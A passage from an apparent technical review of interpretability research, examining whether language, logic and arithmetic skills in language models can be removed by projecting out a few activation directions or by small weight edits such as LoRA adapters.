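The experiments with retrained probes test whether the information needed for recognition is present. Han and colleagues' results suggest that this information can be unimportant for a task. They applied LEACE to the final text vectors of two models that match captions to images. On low-resource languages such as Swahili and Bengali, one model's accuracy fell from 44.1% to 43.0% and the other's from 21.7% to 21.6%. Removing random directions had about the same effect.

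The models' weakness in those languages arose earlier in the network. Three layers before the end, Han and colleagues replaced the vector that summarises a Swahili caption with the vector for the same caption in English. One model's accuracy rose from 22.1% to 69.1%, about the same as with English captions. The model had already failed to extract enough meaning from the Swahili by that layer, and hiding the language at the output couldn't repair that.

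The output language does seem controllable through one direction. Srivastav took the principal component that best separated English from Chinese activations at each layer. In the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B, Chinese answers stayed close to 89% Chinese characters when this component was projected out in early or middle layers. Projecting it out at the last layer cut the share to 17.6%, and the model mostly wrote English instead. Srivastav interprets this as a fallback to English and doesn't claim that the direction is the model's only representation of language.

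Adding the direction had a clearer effect. On 200 school science questions, a moderate amount of it made the model reason in Chinese 98% of the time, while accuracy fell from 92.0% to 80.5%. Most of the lost accuracy came from answers in an invalid format. Of the 174 valid answers, 92.5% were correct, so the model could still use its knowledge of science.

Evidence about competence is weaker. The closest attempt to remove one language by projection is by Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They looked for sparse-autoencoder features that were much more active in one language than in nine others, then projected out the directions of the top two at a single layer. This made three models much worse at predicting text in the target language and had little effect on most other languages. In some layers, removing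 two French features together damaged French more than removing each separately would suggest. Removing French features also damaged Spanish in layers where the two languages shared a feature.

*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) reports a similar result in Llama 3.1 8B with features found by a different method. The damage was greatest in the late layers, but removing the English features changed almost nothing.

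Deng and colleagues conclude that the models lost abilities in one language, but the edits may instead have changed which language the models predict. Both studies measured cross-entropy loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the actual next word. Suppose a model gives the right French word a probability of 0.4. If an edit shifts half of the total probability to English words but leaves the relative probabilities of French words unchanged, the right word's probability falls to 0.2. The loss on that word rises by ln 2, or about 0.69, even though the model's ability in French is the same as before. The large effects in late layers fit this explanation.

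*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that zeroing weights important for only one of three languages did selective damage, while zeroing weights important for all three did severe damage. The researchers edited weights rather than projecting out directions, and they measured damage by perplexity, which is computed from the same loss.

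Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, used projection on the weights to remove facts about fictional authors. Removing a subspace specific to one language made the models forget the facts only in that language, while removing the part shared between languages made them forget the facts in all of them. Forgetting a set of facts in a language is a much smaller loss than forgetting the language itself.

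MGSM is closer to a test of competence because its answers are numbers, which a model can get right in any language as long as it understands the question. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they removed more of the language subspace, so the models evidently still understood the questions. However, that subspace represents the differences among all eleven languages. To test whether competence in one language can collapse, an experimenter could fully project out the directions for Swahili and check whether accuracy on questions with numerical answers falls in Swahili but holds in the other ten languages.

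## Do logic and arithmetic fit in a few dimensions?

Kean and Boix-Adsera reduced accuracy on simple logic problems to chance by removing two directions from one model and one direction from another, with little effect on most other tasks. They probably removed the models' result for whether each argument was valid, rather than the ability to work it out, which takes several steps. There seems to be no comparable result for arithmetic, where adding two numbers also takes several steps. Models use roughly eight to 22 dimensions to represent a number, and the edit that most selectively damages arithmetic changes a far larger part of the network.

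### Finding the smallest sufficient subspace

The studies of refusal and of reading text in images started from a contrast, such as harmful and harmless requests, and removed the directions that separated the two sides. Kean and Boix-Adsera instead looked for the smallest subspace at a given layer that preserves a model's answers when they replace everything outside it with an average. They call this the minimal viable subspace.

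For each rank, their method adjusts the subspace by gradient descent to minimise

L(U) = average over prompts of KL(p ‖ p_U)

Here p is the unmodified model's probability distribution over the next token, and p_U is the distribution when only the subspace spanned by the columns of U is retained. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The method doesn't require the correct answers, because its target is the unmodified model's own output.

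The search can miss a subspace that would have worked, so the smallest rank it finds is an upper bound on the rank needed. In Qwen3-8B, one coordinate accounts for 99.98% of the variance in the activations from layer 6 onwards, and in layers 6 to 14 the search got stuck at a divergence of about 0.69, or ln 2. This is the divergence when a model that was certain of its answer now gives two options equal probability. When Kean and Boix-Adsera fixed two coordinates in the subspace by hand at layer 6, the divergence fell from 0.67 to 0.003. The successful subspaces in later layers overlapped with the high-variance coordinates no more than expected by chance.

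Each logic problem consists of a rule, a fact and a conclusion, and the model must reply 1 if the conclusion follows and 2 if it doesn't. One problem states that a desk is pink and that if the desk is cool, then it is pink. It concludes that the desk is cool. The correct reply is 2, since a desk could be pink without being cool. For a rule of the form "if A, then B", there are four kinds of argument:

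| Fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | B is true | Yes |
| A is false | B is false | No |
| B is true | A is true | No |
| B is false | A is false | Yes |

Kean and Boix-Adsera fitted the subspaces to problems in 11 kinds of wording. They then tested the subspaces on unseen content in the same wordings, on three new kinds of wording (one about sets and subsets), and on problems with made-up words, where real-world plausibility can't help.

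Deeper layers generally needed a lower rank. The clearest results came from a rank-2 subspace at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and a rank-1 subspace at layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-4-12B. Projecting out these subspaces lowered the models' average accuracy from 0.99 to 0.51 on the familiar wordings and from 0.97 to about 0.5 on both the new wordings and the made-up words. The models did about as well as before on factual questions, word recall, one-digit multiplication and a test of ignoring distracting information, and their predictions for ordinary text barely changed. Judging these arguments therefore collapses onto one or two directions by the definition used here.

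Retaining only the subspace had the opposite effect. Accuracy on the three sets of logic problems was 0.99, 0.96 and 0.96, while scores on the other tasks fell to chance or below. The drop on other tasks is unsurprising, because keeping only one or two dimensions fitted to one task would probably ruin performance on almost any other. The ablation is more informative, especially since Kean and Boix-Adsera removed the same subspace they had fitted for retention and never searched for directions whose removal does damage.

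The arithmetic control was easy, however, and a model may have memorized facts such as 4 × 9 = 36. Kean and Boix-Adsera also tried two-digit products but left them out because the unedited Qwen got only half of them right.

### Machinery or verdict?

Kean and Boix-Adsera interpret their results as evidence of specialised mechanisms for logical inference. But the subspace could also simply pass an answer computed in earlier layers to the output.

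Working out whether any of the four kinds of argument is valid takes more than reading a direction. Let a be +1 if the fact is about A and −1 if it is about B, and let b be +1 if the fact affirms that statement and −1 if it denies it. An argument is valid exactly when a × b = 1. If the activations contained only a and b, along separate directions, valid arguments would lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and invalid ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes would have the mean (0, 0), so no linear probe could get a lower training loss than a constant guess. The model has to combine a and b nonlinearly before a linear probe can decode validity.

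Kean and Boix-Adsera could use probes to decode validity almost perfectly by layer 21 of Qwen, and at layer 22 a straight line separates valid from invalid arguments within the rank-2 subspace. The ablation therefore removed an answer the model had already computed. Removing one direction is always enough to hide a yes-or-no answer from linear probes, so we learn little from the low rank about how the model computed it.

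Gemma may have had more left to compute after the edit. The probes became nearly perfect only at layer 24, three layers later, and in a rank-2 version of the subspace the activations cluster by kind of argument. Later layers could still have been converting the kind of argument into a verdict, so Gemma is the better evidence for machinery. Retention at rank 1 leaves one number *per token*, and later attention layers can combine these numbers, so the whole problem need not fit into a single number.

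The models also did worse on PrOntoQA, a test of multi-step deduction, both when the subspace was removed and when only the subspace was kept. A typical problem says that all blints are snicks and that Hannah is a blint, mixes in irrelevant rules, and asks whether Hannah is a snick. The drop after removal suggests that the models use the subspace for more than one kind of logic problem. The subspace could contain logical machinery or a shared signal for "this follows", because PrOntoQA asks for the same sort of verdict. The drop when only the subspace was kept suggests that longer deductions need information from outside it. Qwen scored only 0.736 on this test before any edit, so its score had little room to fall. Kean and Boix-Adsera do not explain the result.

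A simpler possibility is that removing the subspace took away the model's ability to write "1" or "2". This happened at the last layer examined in Qwen. Removing the logic subspace there reduced accuracy to zero on factual questions with answers labelled 1 and 2, but had no effect on the same questions with answers labelled A and B. Zero is far below chance, so the model was no longer giving usable answers. At Gemma's last layer, accuracy fell with both sets of labels, and the difference between them was smaller.

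By contrast, removing the subspace at Qwen's layer 22 did not impair performance on factual questions with answers labelled 1 and 2. Accuracy on the logic problems fell to chance instead of zero, so the model was evidently still choosing between the two labels.

The subspace could still represent the planned reply rather than validity, because 1 meant "valid" in every logic problem. During retention, the later layers received an average in place of almost everything in the prompt, including most of the instructions, yet the model still chose the right label, so what remained must have been enough to push it towards that label. Reversing the labels would show whether the subspace represents validity or the reply.

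The factual questions are also a poor check on other kinds of logic. They came from 59 sources, three of which dealt with logic, and Kean and Boix-Adsera averaged accuracy over all 59. If accuracy on those three fell from 80% to 50%, the average would fall by only 1.5 points.

The Qwen subspace seems to carry the verdict rather than compute it. The ablation still shows that the model represents this verdict separately from what it needs for other tasks, and that later layers can't reconstruct it once it is removed.

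### A weight edit that spoils the sum

The most selective damage to arithmetic came when Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried to stop the open model OLMo-2 7B from reciting passages it had memorised (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025).

Merullo and colleagues used the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights move in a given direction. A direction that matters only for one memorised passage has high curvature for that passage but hardly any for other text, so its average over many texts is low. Directions that matter for many texts have a high average. They therefore removed the parts of the weights with low average curvature.

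For a weight matrix W, they collected the activations entering it and the gradients at its output, which show how the loss would change with each output. They found the main axes of variation of each, v₁, v₂, … for the activations and u₁, u₂, … for the gradients, and rewrote the matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, with C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

The estimated curvature of each piece is λ_i μ_j, where λ_i is the mean squared size of the gradients along u_i and μ_j is that of the activations along v_j. They kept the highest-curvature pieces, enough to make up 60% of the total curvature, and set the other coefficients to zero. They did this to two weight matrices in the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

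This is very different from projecting out a few directions. The matrix has tens of millions of pieces, as many as it has entries. The removed pieces are the ones with the lowest curvature, but together they hold up to 40% of the total, so they probably make up most of the matrix.

The edited matrices also keep their full rank. For example, in the 2 × 2 case, if λ and μ are both (2, 1), the four pieces have curvatures 4, 2, 2 and 1. Removing the last piece keeps 89% of the total curvature and leaves the coefficients C₁₁, C₁₂, C₂₁ and 0, which form a matrix of rank 2 unless C₁₂ or C₂₁ is zero.

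The table shows how much of its original performance the edited model retained.

| Type of task | Share of original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning without numbers | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Results on some individual tests differed even more. Accuracy at evaluating expressions built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not" rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, while accuracy on multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%. On a set of difficult exam questions, the score fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but stayed at about 26% in computer science.

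In one word problem, for example, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model reasoned exactly as the original had, correctly working out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse 160, but then wrote that 20 + 80 + 160 is 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues note that the edited model's answers didn't always follow the original's this closely.

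General damage to the model doesn't seem to explain the loss. Merullo and colleagues compared their curvature edit with an existing method that switches off individual weights to make a model forget chosen passages. Both methods made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and the existing method did a little more harm. Yet the model kept 90% of its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after the existing method and only 66% after the curvature edit.

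Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised the arithmetic problems themselves, or it may calculate with weight directions that it rarely uses for other text. Their experiments don't show which is right.

Arithmetic may also be unusually fragile. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on problems such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing some middle layers lowered accuracy substantially, even though the researchers checked only the first token of the answer. The model mostly kept its ability to summarize articles.

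Retraining didn't fully repair more extensive pruning. When Shrestha and colleagues removed several layers from Llama, its GSM8K score fell from 79.3% to 0.9%, and training on similar problems raised it to only 51.5%. A sum is wrong if a single digit is wrong, so many kinds of damage could hurt arithmetic more than tasks that tolerate small errors. Selective loss of arithmetic is therefore weaker evidence for dedicated arithmetic machinery than it first appears.

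### How models represent numbers

The representation of numbers, at least, may be fairly compact. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the activation at a number's token is well described by a generalised helix, a combination of nine functions of the number a:

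a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first function places the numbers along a line. Each value of T adds a circle that the numbers go around once every T steps. The sine for T = 2 is zero for every whole number, so the helix has only eight dimensions.

To add two numbers, a model can add their positions on each dial. On the T = 10 dial, 27 is at position 7 and 35 is at position 5. These add up to 12, which wraps around to position 2, so the sum ends in 2. On the T = 100 dial, the positions add up to 62. Neighbouring numbers are 3.6 degrees apart on that dial but 36 degrees apart on the T = 10 dial, so using both makes the sum less sensitive to small errors. With a line alone, the positions would have to be extremely precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line that matched GPT-J's number representations almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but adding positions along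 it gave the right sum less than 20% of the time.

To see whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number's token with the fitted helix value for the right number. At the best layer, this restored the model's preference for the right answer 86% as much as inserting the full activation from the correct sum did. When the task was to multiply a number by 1.5, the helix restored only 66% as much, and nine principal components restored more. The helix therefore doesn't capture everything GPT-J uses in calculation.

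Periodic number representations are common in pretrained models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that small models trained from scratch on addition learn them only when the tokenizer splits numbers in certain ways.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses its addition mechanism for calendar and clock questions as well as sums. When asked which month is six months after August, the model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 contribute to the addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

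Feucht and colleagues also looked for the subspace that carries the result. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace where swapping the contents between two problems changes the answer accordingly. It worked best with 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and ordinary sums. These were the largest sizes they tried, so larger subspaces might have worked better.

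*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to Gemma-4-12B, using a 22-dimensional subspace for additions and subtractions with results below 100. Swapping the contents of this subspace produced the intended answer in 69% to 86% of cases. The 11 directions most closely aligned with periodic functions had only 23% of the full subspace's effect, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B, so the helix may describe newer models poorly.

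A compact representation of numbers also doesn't imply a compact method of calculating with them. Kantamneni and Tegmark contrast their account with that of Nikankin and colleagues, who argue that models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics implemented by specific neurons, rather than a single algorithm. For example, one heuristic might favour answers ending in 2 and another answers between 60 and 70, which together would pick out 62.

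The two accounts are partly compatible, since a neuron that responds to the helix's component with period T = 10 would favour answers with a particular last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses additional methods, because the helix for the sum explains less of Llama's behaviour than of the other two models' behaviour.

### Has anyone projected arithmetic out?

No published study seems to have removed arithmetic by projecting out a few directions and shown that other skills survived. Kantamneni and Tegmark came closest. They removed the helix dimensions at the token of the first number in GPT-J, and addition suffered about as much as when they removed the whole activation there. But this mostly deletes the number from the problem, so GPT-J would get the sum wrong even if its ability to add were intact. They also don't report whether GPT-J could still do other things with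 the number, such as repeat it.

Juan and colleagues removed something closer to an output channel. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, and the ten vectors that its output layer uses to score the digits differ in only nine dimensions. They split their 22-dimensional subspace into these nine dimensions and the remaining 13. Removing the nine destroyed the model's immediate answer, but the other 13 still contained the number. For values not used in fitting, Juan and colleagues could identify the number from those 13 dimensions 75.5% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

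The 13 dimensions seem to store the number for writing later digits. When two results started with the same digit, swapping the contents of these dimensions left the first digit unchanged but changed the next one as intended in 77.6% of cases. Removing the nine output dimensions would probably interfere with writing any digit, including those in a date or a phone number, so it wouldn't remove arithmetic selectively.

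A projection fitted to typed sums might also miss sums in other formats. Juan and colleagues used a subspace learned from text to change Gemma's answers to the same kind of problem in an image, and vice versa. On average, this was 53.2% as effective as using a subspace learned for that format. The figure rose to 91.4% after they rotated and rescaled the contents to fit. Gemma thus seems to represent numbers in the same pattern for text and images, but along partly different directions.

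Removing a single attention head can greatly reduce a model's accuracy at arithmetic. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, switched off each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-7B in turn. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 96.8% to 42.9% without one head, and accuracy on division fell from 51.4% to 13.8% without another. Average accuracy across the four operations fell by ten points or more for only three of the heads.

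A head in this model can write to at most 128 of the 4,096 dimensions, so this is narrower than the curvature edit but still involves many more than a few directions. Different operations depended on different heads. The accuracy figures cover only arithmetic, so they don't measure what else these heads do.

Yu and Ananiadou then looked at the neurons that the addition head activates. For each one-digit addition or subtraction, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their contribution to the answer. Switching off the top 99 made the model fail every problem, while switching off all the other neurons in those layers lowered accuracy by only 3.9%. But they chose the neurons separately for each problem, so the result doesn't show that one small set handles arithmetic in general. For example, several of the neurons chosen for 3 + 5 promote the token "8", which wouldn't help with 3 + 4.

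### Are logic and arithmetic separate?

In Gemma-4-12B, one direction was enough to carry the model's verdict on an argument, whereas Juan and colleagues used 22 to control the result of a sum. The comparison is rough because the methods and layers differed, but much of the gap probably arises because a verdict has two possible values and a result below 100 has a hundred. If the model only had to say whether 17 + 35 = 52 is correct, a subspace of rank 1 or 2 might well be enough, but removing it would tell us little about whether the model could still add.

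Several studies have examined whether arithmetic is separate from other skills, but did not look for a low-rank subspace. In *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) trained linear classifiers to distinguish activations for equations from activations for ordinary text. The classifiers were 100% accurate at every layer after the initial embedding, even when the equations were spelled out in words.

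The classifiers' perfect separation isn't strong evidence of different skills, because they were equally good at telling equations in digits from equations in words. They also classified maths word problems as language at every layer, although solving these takes arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to intervene on the model to show that the two abilities are separate.

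In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, the same researchers (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) later found the 2.5% of connections between model components that mattered most for each of ten tasks. They kept those connections intact and gave all the others activations from a version of the problem with a different answer. The connections for calculating with digits overlapped relatively strongly with those for calculating with number words, but much less with those for merely spelling out the same expressions. Connections for arithmetic were generally of little use for grammar, and vice versa. Arithmetic therefore seems largely separate from grammar, though 2.5% of a model's connections is a large structure.

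In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied individual neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each of 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning, they disrupted the 0.1% of neurons most important to the task. On average, this lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Even in the much smaller Llama-7B, 0.1% of the neurons would be about 350, so these groups could affect hundreds of directions.

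Han and colleagues grouped logic, arithmetic and computer code as formal reasoning. Disrupting the neurons for one formal task lowered accuracy on the others by 32.0% on average, the largest effect within any domain. This seems to conflict with the rest of the evidence. Kean and Boix-Adsera's ablation destroyed logical judgements but spared multiplication, while Merullo and colleagues' edit damaged arithmetic but spared logic. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation and usually take it as a sign that two abilities depend on different systems.

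The comparison is loose because the two edits involved different models and different tests. The arithmetic that survived the first edit was one-digit multiplication, and the logic that survived the second was mostly puzzles the model could reason through in writing. But the findings could all be correct. A model might use many of the same neurons for logic and arithmetic but pass on the results along different directions. Kean and Boix-Adsera's ablation would then have blocked the result of one without changing the shared neurons.

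## Can a small weight edit switch off any skill?

An experimenter can also train a small change to a model's weights that makes it worse at a chosen task, instead of removing directions from its activations. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, lowered a small model's scores on 23 of 24 tasks this way, often with little effect on its other scores. They conclude that capabilities occupy low-dimensional subspaces, but their results suggest only that many behaviours are easy to disturb. Other researchers have *improved* skills with much smaller edits, in one case by training only 13 parameters, and those parameters probably don't contain the skill.

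### Low-rank adaptation

Small weight edits often take the form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* as a cheap way to fine-tune large models. It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and trains an addition to it:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W turns a list of d_in numbers into a list of d_out numbers, A is an r × d_in matrix and B is a d_out × r matrix. The product BA has the same shape as W, but its rank is at most r. The constant α scales the edit. B starts at zero, so the edited model matches the original until training begins.

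With r = 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b. For an input x, the edit adds α(a·x)b to the output, so the amount of b added is proportional to how much of a the input contains. Projecting a direction u out of W's output is a special case, because it replaces W with W − u(uᵀW), and the subtracted term has rank 1. LoRA is more flexible because training can choose both a and b.

Each attention matrix in GPT-3 has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million entries. A rank-2 edit to one matrix has 2 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 49,152 trainable numbers, about 0.03% as many.

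Small weight edits can be surprisingly effective. When Hu and colleagues used their method, LoRA, to edit two matrices in each of GPT-3's 96 layers, the model learned to turn questions into database queries with 73.4% accuracy at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. In one matrix, the edit amplified directions that were present but not prominent in the original by a factor of about 20. They suggest that LoRA strengthens features the model has already learned. They didn't expect a low rank to suffice for every task, and thought a task in a language missing from the original training data might need a much higher rank.

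### Training against the right answer

Fu and colleagues attached rank-2 LoRA edits, or adapters, to seven weight matrices in every layer of Llama-3.2-1B. Each training example had a prompt, a right answer and a wrong one. For example, the prompt might ask for the French word for "cat", with "chat" as the right answer and "chien" (dog) as the wrong one. Training minimised

log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer) + penalties

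The most important penalty is the average squared length of what the adapters add to the activations on ordinary text. It trains them to add little when the model isn't doing the target task. Two other penalties keep the adapters' weights small and push many of them towards zero.

In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues edited only the ten components that mattered most for each task. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right option a higher probability than the wrong one. Accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on translation and analogies, 21 on common sense, 28 on moral questions and 43 on indirect object identification. In that last task, the model must complete a sentence such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to" with "Bob" instead of "Alice".

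The edits did little other damage. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was 11.1 before the edits and at most 11.2 after them. The average score across 24 kinds of task started at 0.50 and never fell below 0.47.

For comparison, Fu and colleagues added noise to components that eight existing methods had identified as important. For indirect object identification, this raised perplexity to between 19.7 and 210. The comparison isn't very informative, because only SCALPEL's edit was trained to preserve other abilities.

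Weight edits targeting common sense also lowered accuracy in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 10 points in Qwen3-4B, 13 in Gemma3-2B, 15 in GLM-4-9B, 28 in DeepSeek-R1-8B, 36 in Llama-3.2-1B and 38 in Ministral-8B. Perplexity rose by at most 0.25.

### How much did the models lose?

Most of these drops were partial and didn't amount to collapse in the sense used here. If the starting scores in the paper's appendix also apply to the main experiment, accuracy on the four tasks that appear in both fell to between 59% and 74%, where guessing would give 50%. Indirect object identification may have fallen closer to chance, but the appendix doesn't give its starting score.

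The test sets were also tiny. Fu and colleagues kept a tenth of each task's 200 to 400 examples for testing, so a single answer was worth 2.5 to 5 points. The initial score of 94.9% on common sense matches 37 right answers out of 39. If so, Llama's drop of 21 points was eight answers, and Qwen's drop of 10 points was four. Different parts of the paper report drops of 21, 36 and 38.5 points for common sense in Llama-3.2-1B, which suggests how much the results depend on the details of training.

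The training objective, at least as printed, has a flaw. Fu and colleagues want the model to give the right and wrong answers equal probability, but the loss keeps falling past that point. If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, the first part of the loss is ln 3, or about 1.1. It falls to 0 when the probabilities are equal and to −1.1 when they are reversed, so training favours a model that gives the wrong answer a higher probability. Penalising the square of the gap would fix this. In one of the paper's examples, the right name was 31 points more probable than the wrong one before the edit and 22 points less probable after it. A model that reliably gives the wrong name a higher probability must still be able to distinguish the two.

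In other examples, the difference between the two probabilities fell to 0.000, which Fu and colleagues take as a sign that the capability is gone. But the difference would also be close to zero if both answers had become very unlikely. For example, if their probabilities were 0.0004 and 0.0001, the right answer would still be four times as likely as the other.

An edit could also lower accuracy without affecting the skill. The moral questions take "yes" or "no" as an answer, and "yes" is right for most of the published examples ("Should you keep promises?"), so making "no" more likely after a short question would lower the score. The penalty on ordinary text wouldn't prevent this, since ordinary text contains few such questions. The stable average on other tasks suggests that the edits weren't disrupting every quiz-like prompt, but as in Kean and Boix-Adsera's tests, an average over many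 tasks can stay stable despite a large loss on one.

The appendix reports results for all 24 tasks in the chat version of the model. The score on the targeted task fell by 25.9 points on average, but selectivity varied widely. The edit targeting common sense also cut the average score on other tasks from 0.497 to 0.379, and the edit targeting language generation raised perplexity from 11.1 to 50.6.

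For mathematical computation, accuracy fell from 100% to 0% with no increase in perplexity or loss of average capability. By these measures, this is a cleaner loss of arithmetic than Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit produced. However, if the model was choosing between two answers, 0% means it always preferred the wrong one, which it could hardly do without some ability to tell which was right. The scoring may have been stricter in the appendix, because the unedited model scored below 50% on six tasks, and as low as 12% on one. In that case, the edit might only have stopped the model from giving a number straight after the prompt. Asking it to write out its working would help show whether it could still calculate.

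### Two dimensions, or two per matrix?

Fu and colleagues say that a two-dimensional subspace is enough to disable most capabilities, though they acknowledge that it may not be the smallest or the only one. But each edited matrix gets its own rank-2 update. In Llama-3.2-1B, a full set of adapters edits 112 matrices across 16 layers, using 224 pairs of input and output directions and about 1.4 million trained numbers. If the ten components edited in the main experiment were single matrices, that edit used 20 pairs. In Kean and Boix-Adsera's result, by contrast, removing two directions at one layer was enough.

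Fu and colleagues also compared four ranks. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell at each.

| Rank | Translation | Common sense | Indirect object | Moral | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 | 28 | 44 | 34 |
| 2 | 20 | 21 | 43 | 28 | 20 |
| 4 | 13 | 3 | 25 | 31 | 27 |
| 8 | 15 | 3 | 25 | 28 | 20 |

They are wrong to take the weaker results at ranks 4 and 8 as support for the idea that capabilities are low-dimensional. A rank-8 adapter can make any edit that a rank-2 adapter can, by leaving six of its pairs at zero. If it removes less of a skill, either training failed to find the better edit or the penalties discouraged it, whatever the structure of the skill.

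LoRA's scaling factor is a likely reason for such a failure. If α stayed at 16, the multiplier α/r fell from 16 at rank 1 to 2 at rank 8. Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, proved that dividing by r slows learning as the rank grows, and that dividing by the square root of r avoids this. When Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 at ranks from 4 to 2,048 with the usual scaling, all ranks reached about the same loss, and some of the higher ones did slightly worse. With the corrected scaling, higher ranks did better. These results also weaken Hu and colleagues' evidence that a very low rank is enough, since they used the usual scaling.

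*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) reports that the usual values of α are much too small at low learning rates. In experiments that included a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the best α was at least 256 and grew roughly with the square root of the rank. Fu and colleagues used an even lower learning rate and trained for only 80 to 160 updates (20 passes over 160 to 320 examples in batches of 40). Their higher-rank adapters may simply have needed more training.

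The differences between ranks also involve few test questions. Averaged over the five tasks, accuracy fell by 26 points at ranks 1 and 2, 20 at rank 4 and 18 at rank 8. The main evidence for preferring rank 2 to rank 1 comes from the common-sense task, where seven more answers changed.

A useful test would be to train the same adapters to lower accuracy on a category that cuts across skills, such as all questions that mention an animal. If this worked without lowering accuracy on other questions, the success of low-rank edits would be better evidence of what LoRA can do than of how models organise their skills.

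### Small edits that improve skills

A small edit can change a behaviour that a large part of the network produces. Suppose a network uses millions of weights to work out whether an argument is valid, and a matrix W then writes the verdict along a unit vector u, as +1 or −1. Replacing W with W − 2u(uᵀW) reverses every verdict. This edit has rank 1, but the network still works out whether each argument is valid, and must do so to get every answer wrong. One way to detect cases like this is to retrain the network briefly, which can bring back a skill that an edit seemed to remove.

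Research on fine-tuning offers many examples of small changes with large effects. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few numbers they needed to train to teach a model a task. They wrote the model's full list of weights as

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

where θ₀ is the original weights, z is a list of d trainable numbers and P is a fixed random projection that spreads them over all the weights. They defined the intrinsic dimension as the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score from training every weight. For RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million parameters, it was about 200 for judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, and about 800 for judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

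These edits have few parameters but are not low-rank, because even one number multiplied by a random matrix generally changes the weight matrix in every direction. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret the intrinsic dimension as the length of a task's description *given the original model*. The intrinsic dimension fell as they trained a model on more text, and it tended to be lower in larger models. This suggests that it measures how much the model still has to learn rather than the size of the skill.

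Newer models need even smaller edits. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) kept two main directions of each weight matrix fixed and trained a few numbers, shared across the model, that control how the edit recombines them. Training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the school maths problems in GSM8K from 76% to 91%. The paper also reports a rise from 88.2% to 91.8% for the same model, using a starting figure from earlier work, so some of the larger gain may come from things like answer format. But training 13 numbers also raised the average score on six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters.

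Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. The number of parameters needed also depended on the training method and the model. The 91% came from reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Imitating worked solutions gave only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Llama models typically needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems before. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports that the intrinsic dimension of a single maths task also changes with the style of reasoning in the training solutions.

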